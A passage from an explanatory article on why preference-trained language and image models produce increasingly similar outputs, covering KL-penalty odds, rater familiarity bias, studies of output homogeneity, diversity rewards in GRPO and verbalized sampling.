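| Personal model for someone in the training data | about 320 | over 2 hours | the same |

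The same participants took about 11 seconds to choose between two paintings, so comparisons would be quicker to collect, though the timing test included only five people. Users can also express a preference without rating anything, for example by giving Krea 2 pictures in a style they want it to follow.

A product that collects votes as people use it could build personal profiles with little extra work if it records who cast each vote. This is harder with most public datasets. Maerten and colleagues list five large collections of preferences for generated images, and none has labels designed for studying individual users. The second version of Pick-a-Pic does include user IDs, with over a million choices from about 5,000 people, an average of more than 200 each. Researchers could already use it to test how much of the disagreement in a pooled reward comes from stable differences in taste.

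## Why do outputs become more alike?

A reward that combines opposing tastes can push a generator towards one compromise. Outputs can also become more alike when everyone shares a taste and the reward model has captured it exactly, because the usual training objective turns small differences in score into very large differences in probability.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to open a story in two ways, and the first opening scores 1 point higher. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the odds after training are:

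odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((score of A − score of B) / β)

With β at 1, the model writes the first opening 2.7 times as often as the second. This happens to match the readers' choices, since a 1-point lead on the Bradley-Terry scale means that they choose the first 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the model writes the first about 22,000 times as often. The second opening almost disappears, although readers still choose it 27% of the time and the scores are still correct.

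GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this narrowing, known as mode collapse, results from the training objective, whichever algorithm is used to optimise it. They also point out that training doesn't change the relative odds of two outputs with equal scores. If a fresh opening was 100 times rarer than an equally scored stock one before training, it stays 100 times rarer, whatever the value of β.

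Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward for good but rare outputs until they are as likely as a good output that the starting model often produces. With β at 0.1, the fresh opening needs an extra 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46 points. The researchers report more variety and no loss of quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules. For questions of taste, a developer would still have to decide which outputs are good enough for the extra reward.

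*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards similar outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the output's probability, so that the model produces outputs in proportion to their rewards. If only two outputs were possible, with rewards of 3 and 2, the model would produce them 60% and 40% of the time. This method suits Bradley-Terry scores poorly, because only the differences between those scores have meaning. Adding 100 to both scores should therefore change nothing, but it would make the two outputs almost equally likely.

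### Why votes on pairs miss repetition

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked language models to continue a story that begins "Without a goodbye". They print three continuations from an ordinary prompt, and in all three a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

As with the "galactic" stories, a rater who sees one pair at a time can't tell how often the model writes the same thing. The reward model scores each story separately, so a story doesn't score lower because the model has already named a thousand other characters Elara.

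Raters could express a preference for variety if they compared sets of outputs, such as two grids of four pictures. Comparing sets is quick with pictures but slow with stories.

### A liking for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues propose a second cause, which lies in the votes. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and text that is easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward contains a bonus for familiar wording:

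reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

The base model is a language model that has had only its initial training, so the probability it assigns to a text roughly measures how conventional that text is. A positive α means raters favour conventional text even when it is no better.

To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more probable answer in a pair tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

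The effect is clear, but some of it may not be bias. Of two equally correct answers, the more conventional one may be more helpful because it is clearer. Helpfulness ratings are also only a loose guide to what people want from fiction. Still, the readers who preferred ChatGPT's simple poems to those of famous poets may also have favoured the familiar.

With such a bonus, training raises the starting odds between two equally good outputs to the power 1 + α/β. If a stock opening starts out 9 times as likely as an equally good fresh one, the odds stay at 9 to 1 without the bonus. They become 81 to 1 if α equals β, and 729 to 1 if β is half of α. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a perfectly estimated reward can still contain the raters' preference for conventional answers.

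### How alike are language models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with a score of 1 for identical lists. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

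The study's baseline makes these numbers look more dramatic than they are. The baseline is the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

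Time metaphors are among the most repetitive cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. People might not be more original, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### How much comes from preference training?

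Jiang and colleagues left the cause of the similarity to later research, but they found that reward models agree less with people on answers that people rate about equally. This could contribute to the similarity, because with β at 0.1, mistakenly scoring one answer half a point above another becomes odds of 148 to 1 in its favour.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of outputs after each stage of training for two versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, on 15 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did the same for poems by Tülu 3. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety in meaning.

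| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Verifiable-reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Tülu 3 (70 billion parameters), poems | −54% | −22% | not included | 24% after DPO |

Only the DPO column shows the effect of preference training. DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in Olmo 3 Instruct and in the Tülu 3 poems, but very little in Olmo 3 Think. The Think version was first fine-tuned on the outputs of two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. These figures may not apply to training on human votes, because a GPT model judged some of the Instruct version's pairs.

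Outputs may start to become alike even earlier, in the base model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had a base version of Llama 3.1 write a metaphor about time after the words "Sure! Happy to help", and it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. They also fine-tuned the base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still usually compared time to a river, and learned the sandwich comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. So preference training often strengthens a tendency that the model already has. The tendency is not universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

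Losing variety also doesn't always harm readers. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories per prompt with each model. The base model's stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the fully trained models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The trained models also used a wider range of words and phrases, so a developer who measured variety only by counting different words would have concluded that it had increased.

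### A larger KL penalty

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 would cut the odds in the first example from 22,000 to 1 back to 2.7 to 1. A higher β also limits how much the policy can improve, and it preserves only the variety that the starting model has.

*Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör, 2026) describes a case where the KL penalty reduced variety. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate books, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. They measured variety with MTLD, roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. For English to Turkish, the model trained without a KL penalty scored 1,086. With the penalty's weight (β) set to 0.2, it scored 606, because the penalty pulled it towards a fine-tuned model that scored 167.

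### Rewards for variety within a group

GRPO already produces several outputs for each prompt, so a developer can reward each one for differing from the rest. Each output needs its own variety score, because a score shared by the whole group would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Krea used a reward of this kind for the language model that expands short requests into detailed image prompts. When rewards for image quality dominate, such a model can settle on one safe style that always scores well. Lee and colleagues therefore reward visual differences among the pictures made from each group of expanded prompts. They measure these differences with DINOv3, a vision model that represents a picture's content as numbers. They tried reducing this reward's weight during training, but once it became too small, the pictures quickly lost their variety. Krea now keeps the reward active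 throughout training. Krea gives no measurements, but the loss of variety fits the theory, since the pressure towards one style lasts as long as the training does.

Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör reward variety in wording. One version of their variety reward is 1 minus a translation's average word overlap with the other candidates for the same sentence. It makes up 20% of the total reward, alongside COMET (40%), BLEU (30%) and a length penalty (10%). A candidate with an average overlap of 0.2 gains 0.06 points over one with 0.5, which exactly offsets a COMET score 0.15 lower. Another version measures how much each candidate adds to the group's range of word pairs. They needed the length penalty because the model had begun to write longer translations, which tend to contain more distinct phrases.

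| MTLD score | Fine-tuning only | GRPO, no variety reward | GRPO, low-overlap reward | GRPO, word-pair reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 96 | 133 | 145 | 155 |
| German to English | 92 | 111 | 127 | 122 |
| English to German | 143 | 199 | 193 | 198 |
| English to Turkish | 167 | 202 | 1,086 | 1,102 |

In the first three rows, GRPO without any variety reward produced most or all of the gain. The large gain in the last row is hard to trust because the MTLD score varied erratically with the weight of the low-overlap reward. It was 133 at a weight of 10%, 1,086 at 20%, 182 at 30% and 958 at 60%. Yule's I, another measure of vocabulary, rose from 62 to 74 and then stayed at about 76. At 60%, BLEU fell from 9.0 to 3.3 as the model chose unusual words that made the translation worse.

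With the standard 20% weight, the low-overlap reward left COMET scores about the same or slightly higher, so the extra variety doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. But each result comes from one training run, and no readers judged whether the richer vocabulary improved the books.

Developers who train directly on pairs can change how they choose those pairs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours good but rare responses when selecting training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

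### Asking for several answers

A user can recover some variety without retraining the model. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for five answers with a probability for each, and can limit the request to answers with a probability below 10%. If the model has collapsed, its most likely response to "tell me a joke" is always the same joke, but when it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, its most likely response is a varied set, which may be closer to what the base model would have produced.

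In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for every answer at once, or slightly worse.

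Rewording the request has a similar but limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The models seem to have used their less common ideas more often without finding many new ones.

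### When sameness is acceptable

In a technical manual, a translator should use the same term for the same valve every time, so a reward for unusual wording would do harm. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör chose literature for their experiments partly because literal translation is often acceptable, or even preferable, in technical texts and news. Losing variety can also help in programming. On short exercises, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the loss to a narrower range of correct answers, and the rest to the removal of wrong ones.

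Similar outputs are of little use to someone who wants options. An illustrator who asks for twenty directions gains little from twenty versions of one composition. Such requests are common: brainstorming made up about 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected from real chatbot users. Similar outputs also do harm when many people use the same model for work that should be distinctive, even if each person is happy with the one result they see.

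In literary translation, it matters a great deal if a model makes Myśliwski and O. Henry sound like the same author. It hardly matters if the model would translate the same novel almost the same way again, because a reader needs only one good translation. A reward that compares candidate translations of a single sentence can't detect similarity between authors, and neither can a reader who judges one passage at a time.
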